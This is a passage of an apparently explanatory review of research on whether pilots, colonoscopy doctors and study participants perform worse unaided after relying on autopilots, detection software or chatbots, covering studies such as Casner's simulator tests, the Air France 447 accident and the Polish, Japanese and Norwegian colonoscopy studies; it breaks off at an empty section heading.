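In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published a study of pilots who learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but cognitive skills such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations deteriorated significantly. American rules now make a similar distinction. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

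Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. In a simulator at a NASA research centre, they tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but was told not to point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

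The pilots flew fairly well by hand. On the arrival into the airport area, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on, 23% with only the autopilot off, and 15% on raw data. They missed 2%, 10% and 10% of their assigned altitudes, in the same order, by more than 300 feet. None of these differences was statistically significant, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate one. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off, so they had apparently kept the skill with little practice.

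When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they made more speed errors with partial automation than with none. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments with the flight director and autothrottle on, but only 2 of 32 on raw data, with neither aid. Casner and colleagues saw a similar but weaker pattern on the arrival, and suggest that pilots may not fully understand the autothrottle when they use it without the autopilot. If so, some errors after the autopilot disconnects come from misunderstanding the automation that is still running.

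The pilots did much worse at navigation. They had to use radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which they had all learned to do in training but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But four failed to begin a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the whole task without an error.

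The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the alerts that would normally identify them.

| False reading | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude |
| Heading | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
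| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not check further. With the faulty altimeter, 75% strayed from their altitude, including all five who had not looked at another altimeter. The airspeed fault was harder because every airspeed display was wrong. Half the pilots had at most two stall warnings before they resolved it, and the others had between four and thirteen. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on any of the three faults, perhaps because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

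### Faded skill or wandering attention?

Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and no earlier scores for the pilots they tested. They inferred decay from the pattern of errors and from the pilots' reports that they had once learned these skills well but no longer practised them. The study therefore shows how well the pilots performed unaided, but not how much worse they performed than pilots who had never used the automation. Some of the navigation errors might have happened in any era, especially with an unhelpful second pilot and an airport that most of the tested pilots had never flown to.

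About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% on raw data. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have lost the skill because they fell out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigates.

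That is plausible but hard to establish with 16 people, since the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. People who are easily distracted may also navigate worse whether or not they have used automation for years. But inattention during the test does not explain everything, because the pilots' minds wandered only 5% of the time when they navigated without the computer, and they still made many errors. Retesting them after an hour's practice would have helped to show whether they had lost the skill or just needed time to recover it.

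### Weaker hand-flying among long-haul pilots

A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), did find that long-haul pilots flew less precisely by hand than short-haul pilots. The 126 randomly selected airline pilots, grouped by rank (captain or first officer) and route length, flew an approach on raw data. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

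*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, gives more detail on the two groups that differed most. The 27 long-haul captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous month, and the 30 short-haul first officers had made 16.6. After an abandoned landing near Munich, the researchers disabled the autopilot, and the pilots had to fly the second approach by hand without the flight director. The captains' typical deviations from the ideal path were more than twice as large as the first officers'. Seven of the 27 captains exceeded the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two of the 30 first officers.

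The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. The 2016 study reduced the age problem by including long-haul first officers and short-haul captains, and still found that route type mattered most. But its long-haul and short-haul pilots still flew different aircraft.

These results conflict with Casner's less than they seem to, because the two studies measured performance differently. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as a course needle reaching the end of its scale. The German researchers measured how closely pilots held the ideal path, so they could detect a loss of precision that would rarely count as an error in Casner's study. Casner's team also noticed some "rustiness" in hand-flying. Their pilots flew Boeing 747-400s, which are mostly used on long routes, so they probably resembled the less practised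 German group, but the study had no short-haul group for comparison.

The studies also recruited pilots differently. Casner's pilots volunteered, while the airline in the 2014 study assigned nearly all the participants as part of their normal duties. Confident pilots may be more willing to volunteer to have their skills tested.

Haslbeck and Hoermann blame automation for the loss, but their comparison cannot separate its effect from that of long flights. Both groups flew highly automated aircraft. A pilot who spends ten hours crossing an ocean lands less often than one who flies four short trips a day, with or without an autopilot. The study does show that skill varies with practice, even among professionals with thousands of hours.

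An older experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of automation. In a 1995 simulator study described by Haslbeck and colleagues, Veillette compared the hand-flying of pilots used to automated cockpits with that of pilots used to conventional ones. The pilots used to automation deviated significantly more from the ideal path. This comparison would be hard to repeat now because few airline pilots fly without modern automation.

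Pilots may not realise they need practice. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes an experiment in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. Their performance on all five fell below the American standard for an airline pilot's licence, although they believed they were still highly skilled.

### After months away from the cockpit

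Honeywell, which makes aircraft electronics, studied pilots who had stopped flying altogether. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), its report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared 24 pilots in three groups of eight. One group was current, another had last flown the aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and the third 12 to 24 months earlier. Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, in either an Airbus A320 or a Boeing 737, with the automation available. The researchers stopped at set points to ask what the pilot was thinking and doing.

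The pilots who had been away seemed to have lost knowledge of the automation especially. They often knew what information they wanted but not which page of the flight management system it was on. Those away longest were more likely to select the wrong autopilot mode or forget how to select the right one. They also had more trouble with company procedures and rules of thumb for quick calculations. The pilots appeared weaker at collecting information, combining it and making estimates, while their prediction, planning and communication seemed to hold up better.

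Pilots still had other knowledge, including how the aircraft's controls and engines worked and what a normal flight should look like. Those who had often flown from Phoenix or Los Angeles easily remembered local details such as taxiways.

The practical effects were mostly small. When air traffic control asked for a faster climb, pilots who had been away took 5 to 8 seconds longer to act. All 24 still made a stable approach to the runway. Eleven of the 16 who had been away came back about five months later, and ten of them again flew a stable approach. The eleventh abandoned the landing after realising the flaps were not set properly.

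Lubold and colleagues attributed only some of the weaknesses to time away. Half the pilots made mistakes programming a holding pattern, a loop that an aircraft flies while it waits, and current pilots were as likely to do so as the others. Some may never have learned the task well. Others may have done routine tasks the same way for so long that they had forgotten the underlying knowledge. Even some current pilots, for example, struggled to find familiar information when the flight paperwork came in a new layout.

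Much of the analysis rests on the researchers' interpretation of what eight people in each group said and did, so some differences could be due to chance. Nobody tested the pilots before they stopped flying. The five-month follow-up included no current pilots, and those who returned for it may have remembered the first test. The study does suggest that the pilots who had been away kept some of their knowledge, because they recalled more as the simulated flight went on.

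The experiment also differs from Casner's because its pilots had lost practice at flying both with and without automation, whereas Casner's pilots flew regularly but rarely without automation. Using an aid is a skill that can fade, so someone returning to work after a long absence may do worse with the aid as well as without it.

### International concern about dependence

In a working paper for the 2019 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, four governments asked ICAO to recommend ways for pilots to maintain their manual flying skills. They also wanted countries to identify and reduce "automation dependency". According to ATW's *US-led group urges ICAO to study cockpit automation dependence*, the governments were Canada, Peru, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States, and they believed automation had made flying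 safer.

An ICAO working group has found that training and guidance lag behind cockpit technology, and that many pilots rely too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills. *ICAO Study*, an *Aviation Week* article by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, summarises these findings but gives no figures. The findings are consistent with the German results, although a skilled pilot may also leave the autopilot on because of company policy or tiredness.

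### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet. The captain had left for a rest break a few minutes earlier, so two copilots were at the controls. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

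| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes manual control and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speed readings |
| 31 seconds | The speed display on the left side recovers |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree again |
| 97 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
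| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. On Flight 447, the copilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. By the time the captain returned, the crew would have needed to understand the situation very well and act decisively to recover, but none of the three men ever identified the stall.

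The crew's first task was simply to recognise that they had lost reliable airspeed readings and follow a procedure for setting the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust. But they had to do this in the dark and in turbulence, with several warnings appearing at once. The aircraft was also near its maximum altitude, where large control movements are dangerous. They had less than a minute before the stall warning became continuous, so knowledge that would have come back with an hour's practice could not help them.

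The copilots' missing ability was partly one they had never acquired, so it would be misleading to call this simply skill decay. Both had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but neither had trained in it, or in manual flying, at high altitude. They had practised responding to stalls only at lower altitudes, where they knew the warning was coming. The captain had once practised a stall at 33,000 feet while training on an older Airbus, but he came back too late to see how this one had begun.

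The aircraft's design made the situation harder to understand. No display clearly showed the crew that the computers had detected conflicting airspeeds. The flight director's bars disappeared and then returned, at times signaling the pilot to raise the nose. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the data that triggered it. When the copilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which could have made the right action seem wrong.

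The BEA also found causes outside the cockpit. The aviation industry already knew that ice could block the probes, and Air France had fitted a replacement model to its first aircraft two days before the crash. The European regulator had decided not to require the change. Earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings had often failed to follow the procedure, but nobody had corrected the problem. The captain had not formally said which copilot was in charge during his break, and the airline's training did not prepare two copilots to manage an emergency without him.

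Legal responsibility for the crash remains in dispute. A French court cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023, having found errors but no certain causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026 an appeals court reversed the ruling and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). Both have denied the charges, and the legal battle is likely to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

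Casner's pilots faced a similar loss of airspeed readings in the simulator, and 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning. That is encouraging, but they were flying a different aircraft and knew they were in an experiment. The BEA warns that pilots in a simulator usually have some idea what will go wrong, so their training does not reproduce the shock of a real failure. Simulator experiments have the same weakness, and may overestimate how well pilots would cope if the automation suddenly stopped on an ordinary flight.

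## Do clinicians get worse at working alone after using AI?

After experienced doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI for some of their patients, they found fewer precancerous growths in the patients they examined without it. No study has shown that such a loss lasts after the AI is gone, and some studies have found no loss. Clinicians are harder to test than pilots, who can all be given the same fault in a simulator. A doctor may find fewer growths in a given month because that month's patients had fewer.

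### What detection software does

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. The main targets are polyps, which are small growths on the lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and removing them helps prevent it. Doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*.

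Detection software analyses the live video and marks suspicious areas, typically with a box on the screen and sometimes a sound. The doctor decides whether each marked area is a polyp. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor also has to steer the camera well and expose the whole lining.

The standard measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it. But the rate also depends on who the patients are. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones.

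Randomised trials suggest that AI helps clinicians while they are using it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 people in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Many studies of routine practice have found no such benefit.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used a trial at four clinics that introduced AI software in November and December 2021. From then on, the software ran automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

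The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

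The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The rate was 25.3% (186 of 734) on days when the AI was on. The reliance gap was about 3 points, small enough to be due to chance.

The doctors were still using AI for other patients throughout the second period, so the study suggests that their unaided work was worse while AI was part of their routine. It does not show a lasting loss, because the researchers never tested the doctors after a period without AI.

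In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the result "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". If deskilling means skill decay, it probably doesn't explain the result. The doctors still performed almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits.

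Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI to draw a box may keep searching less actively when the AI is off. Casner's pilots may have had a similar problem when their minds wandered from the flight.

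Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the study more favourably in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title. They suggest that doctors shift their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the lining and deciding which growths matter. They consider this "skill reallocation" safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The Polish data do not show whether doctors improved at anything else.

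### Could something else explain the fall?

Patients in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the adjustment divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remain.

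Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, makes this more likely. The clinics used the free capacity to take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani suggests that doctors may have been rushed or tired. That is possible, but the study did not count screening colonoscopies. If the extra patients mostly replaced screening patients, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The waiting-list patients may still have had fewer adenomas.

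The researchers also had no records of withdrawal time, meaning how long doctors spent inspecting the lining. Shorter inspections could explain the fall, whether doctors hurried because the clinic was busy or because AI had made them less thorough. With those records, the researchers could at least have told whether doctors were searching for less time or searching less effectively.

With only 19 doctors, a few can strongly affect the average. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result is followed by a more ordinary one even if skill has not changed.

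Margondai and colleagues add that the other outcomes did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, though with a wider margin of error. Advanced adenomas, which are larger or look more dangerous under the microscope, stayed level, but doctors found only about 50 of them before AI was introduced and 40 after, too few to rule out a moderate decline. A less attentive doctor might also miss small growths before larger ones.

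The results from the days with AI are a stronger reason for doubt. If the software helped as much as it does in trials, detection on those days should have been well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. A change in the patients or working conditions would lower detection both with and without AI, as happened in the clinics. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group have become worse from using it elsewhere.

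In the paper, the team argues that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change for other reasons in such a short period. But in their published reply to letters about the study, they call the work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials with careful attention to comparison groups.

### American clinics with and without AI

Unlike the Polish study, a much larger study of American veterans' hospitals included facilities that went without AI during the same months. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 randomly chosen facilities that received AI and 97 that did not. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

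Doctors at the comparison facilities were not switching between days with and without the new devices, so a weakened comparison group is unlikely to explain the higher rate at the AI facilities. This is evidence against the Polish team's suggestion as a full explanation for the benefits seen in trials, but not against their finding about unaided work.

The researchers had no record of which colonoscopies used AI, so they could not examine unaided work separately. About three-quarters of the 124 doctors who answered a survey said they used AI in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. If doctors used AI for 80% of patients and found adenomas in 58% of those patients, the overall rate would be 54.9% if unaided detection had dropped to 42.5%. The overall rate could be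 the same if AI had added less and unaided detection had not changed.

Dominitz and colleagues describe the effect on unaided skill as undetermined. A quarter of the doctors surveyed worried about relying too much on the software, but that worry is not a measurement of their skill.

### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, tracked colonoscopies with and without AI separately at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed the software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers then matched patients with similar recorded characteristics, leaving 2,356 in each group.

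To look for changes over time, researchers kept a running total of how far doctors' results were above or below an expected rate. A lasting change in performance alters the slope of this total. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before AI was introduced maintained a higher rate in their colonoscopies without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

This is good evidence against a large, inevitable loss, because the doctors used AI for far longer than those in Poland. But everyone at the centre also gained three years of experience, which could have hidden a loss of unaided skill, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The doctors also kept using AI for other patients throughout, so this study, like the Polish one, doesn't show what happens after AI is withdrawn.

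### Large lesions and small ones

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026), a letter about the Japanese study, raised a different concern. Larger adenomas, high-grade adenomas (those with severely abnormal cells) and invasive cancers were all significantly more common among the findings without AI. Henry and East suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

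In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reports that doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas (4.6%) without AI and 72 (3.0%) with it. The doctors found 31 cancers (1.8%) without AI and 16 (0.7%) with it.

These percentages are probably shares of all the growths doctors found, not shares of patients. Seventy-nine out of 2,356 patients would be 3.4%, but the reported figure is 4.6%. Doctors using AI find many additional tiny adenomas, so serious growths become a smaller share of the total even if doctors find just as many. Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears, and the same may be true of the larger adenomas.

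The difference in cancers remains, and chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Okumura's team thinks the patients examined without AI probably had more cancers to begin with, despite the matching. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, and growths of that size are hard to overlook whether or not the AI marks them. A difference between the patients is therefore a more plausible explanation than distraction, but the study cannot rule distraction out.

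Henry and East's broader point holds even if AI does not distract anyone. The adenoma detection rate counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with several large ones. It has been a useful predictor of later cancers, probably because doctors who find more adenomas inspect the lining more carefully. Software that marks tiny adenomas can raise the rate without more careful inspection, and the rate may then stop predicting how well patients are protected.

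This also makes the rate harder to use as a measure of unaided skill. A doctor might learn from the software to notice tiny adenomas but become less thorough about looking behind folds. Their unaided rate could stay the same while they missed more dangerous growths. Conversely, the doctors in Poland may have missed mainly small adenomas that were unlikely to become cancer.

The Polish rate also left out sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas but can lead to cancer too. In a letter printed with van de Sande's, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried about doctors' ability to find these lesions. Budzyń's team agreed in its reply that any loss of skill might be greater for these lesions, because detecting them takes more mental effort.

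### After AI is taken away

The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori was also senior author on the Polish study.

The researchers calculated the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure includes serrated lesions, but it relies on doctors' estimates of polyp size.

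| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced group appeared to improve mainly because the three doctors with the highest initial rates performed most of its colonoscopies in the last phase.

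Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in Poland was an effect of using AI during the same period, and that it fades once AI is gone. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill. The study found no lasting loss among the Norwegian doctors, but they did no unaided colonoscopies during the AI phase, so nobody knows whether their unaided work got worse then and later recovered.

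The study could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, almost as large as the one in Poland. AI had not improved their detection, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. The last phase lasted months, so the average could have hidden a brief dip at the start.

For the less experienced doctors, unchanged performance might be a bad sign. Their colonoscopies in the last phase came about 17 months after those in the first, on average, and doctors early in their careers might normally improve in that time. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The study had no similar group who never used AI, so it cannot show whether AI hindered these doctors' learning.

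### Trainees and other specialties

For trainees, the greater worry is that they never acquire a skill, which *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) calls "upskilling inhibition". The little evidence on this from colonoscopy is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later independent work than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily account for the result.

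Evidence from radiology and pathology mostly shows that wrong answers from AI can mislead doctors while they are using it. Heudel, in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, reviewed several specialties and cites a 12% rise in unnecessary recalls when AI gave radiologists wrong prompts. Heudel also cites pathologists who reversed more than 30% of their diagnoses under time pressure. The same doctors might do perfectly well without AI, so these results don't show whether using it makes them worse at working alone.

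*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to this question. Eight radiology residents scored the severity of lung damage on 150 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19 under three conditions: without AI, with AI available on request, and with AI built into the display. Comparing these conditions measures the reliance gap, but not the effect of long-term AI use on unaided skill.

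Reviews of the field have few studies to draw on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI. The Japanese and Norwegian studies are also direct evidence, and neither found a decline. Still, in a 2026 survey of American health workers reported in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

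### A trial that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order. That design works well if the effect of AI vanishes as soon as doctors stop using it. Otherwise, doctors who start with AI will carry its effect into their period without AI, which will bias the comparison. A long break between the periods would help, but nobody knows how long it would need to be.

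Comparing separate groups avoids this problem. Researchers would first measure every doctor's unaided detection, then randomly assign each clinic to spend perhaps a year using AI for nearly all colonoscopies or for none. Assigning whole clinics would stop doctors in the comparison group from picking up habits from colleagues who use AI. Researchers would then switch the AI off and test both groups immediately, and again after three months of ordinary work without it.

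If doctors who never used AI found adenomas in 30% of patients at both tests, the results for the AI group would be fairly easy to interpret.

| AI group, tested at once | AI group, tested three months later | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | No measurable loss |
| 24% | 30% | A loss that ordinary practice reversed |
| 24% | 27% | Half of the loss remained |
| 24% | 24% | A loss that three months of practice did not reduce |

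The difference between the groups at the first test measures how much worse doctors perform unaided after using AI, and the difference at the second measures how much of that shortfall remains. Because both groups would work in the same months, a change in season or in national screening policy should affect them about equally. The comparison group would also show how much doctors improve through experience alone.

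Besides the detection rate, researchers would need to measure how many advanced adenomas and serrated lesions doctors find, and how long they spend inspecting the colon, excluding time spent removing polyps. For some patients, a second doctor could repeat the colonoscopy immediately and count the growths the first had missed. This count depends less on how many growths the patients have than the detection rate does.

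All the doctors could also watch the same recorded colonoscopies and point out the polyps. If the AI group did as well as the others on the recordings but inspected real patients more hastily, the likely cause would be lower effort, which would need a remedy other than retraining. But the recordings could not test how well doctors expose the lining of the colon.

The trial would need about 820 colonoscopies per group at each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland. The real number would be higher because results from the same doctor or clinic tend to be similar. Taking part should be ethically acceptable because the American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline makes no recommendation for or against using AI in colonoscopy.

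The veterans' hospitals already had much of what such a trial needs, including randomly chosen facilities with and without AI and more than 110,000 colonoscopies after the devices arrived. Researchers could have added the missing part by turning the devices off at the end and continuing to measure detection. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy AI for all its facilities, so researchers planning a new trial would have to find clinics still willing to work without it.

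## What do experiments show when AI help is taken away?

In most of these experiments, people who had practised with an AI chatbot later did worse on their own than people who had practised without one. The gap is probably due more to missed practice and lower effort than to a loss of skill. Unlike the doctors in the colonoscopy studies, most participants were beginners or were doing a short, unfamiliar task. Random assignment makes the comparisons more reliable, but most of the experiments lasted about an hour or less.

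### Fractions with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had a chatbot for the first 12. It already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot was then removed, and everyone did the last three alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

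The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%.

The way the researchers excluded participants makes this first result unreliable. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. This rule and an attention check that a few people failed removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 AI users. If everyone excluded had scored zero on the test, both groups would have averaged about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but many of those excluded could barely do fractions, so the true gap may be much smaller than 17 points.

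Liu and colleagues corrected the problem in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first solved three easy problems alone, and the researchers used those scores to decide whom to exclude. They excluded 11.7% of AI users and 12.9% of controls. Controls also had a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the test, so both groups lost something from their screens.

| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved by controls | Skipped after AI | Skipped by controls |
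|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment is the better guide, and it found a gap of only 6 points in correct answers. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance, so this experiment gives little support to the claim in the paper's title that AI reduces persistence. The gap in correct answers remained among people who had solved all three easy problems at the start. Those who had used AI solved 78% of the test problems, and the controls solved 85%.

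### Missed practice or lost ability?

The control group in the second experiment had just worked through 11 problems themselves, and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Participants who copied answers from the chatbot got much less practice. One of the three test problems exactly repeated a practice problem, and another contained part of that same problem, so controls who had worked it out a few minutes earlier had an advantage.

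The 6 points are therefore an unaided shortfall, because the AI users did worse than they would have without the chatbot. But this shortfall is weak evidence of skill decay, since adults are unlikely to lose school arithmetic in a quarter of an hour.

Liu and colleagues also found that people who said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers scored 11 points lower on the test than on the easy problems, while controls scored 1 point higher. The easy problems took one step and most of the test problems took more, so the drop alone doesn't show that the answer-seekers had lost ability. But the controls faced the same increase in difficulty, and the answer-seekers fell behind them.

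How people used the chatbot made a large difference to their scores.

| What people said they did | Number of people | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the chatbot | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no chatbot (controls) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

These results don't establish that asking for hints protects learning, because people chose how to use the chatbot. In the last two rows, the non-users did 12 points better than the controls, although neither group had help from AI. The non-users were probably more able or more motivated in ways that three easy problems could not reveal. Similar differences could explain why people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers.

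Lower effort could explain part of the shortfall. In both fraction experiments, the AI users' extra skipped problems account for about half of the gap in correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They did not pay people for correct answers. Doing so would have helped show how many of the skipped problems the AI users could have solved.

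The reading experiment points more towards effort. Its 201 participants answered questions like those on American college admission tests, each about two short texts that disagreed. The five practice questions were unlikely to improve an adult's reading much, although they would make the format familiar. Yet the AI group was 13 points behind on the test. It also skipped more questions, if answers given in under five seconds, too little time to read the texts, are counted as skips.

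### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

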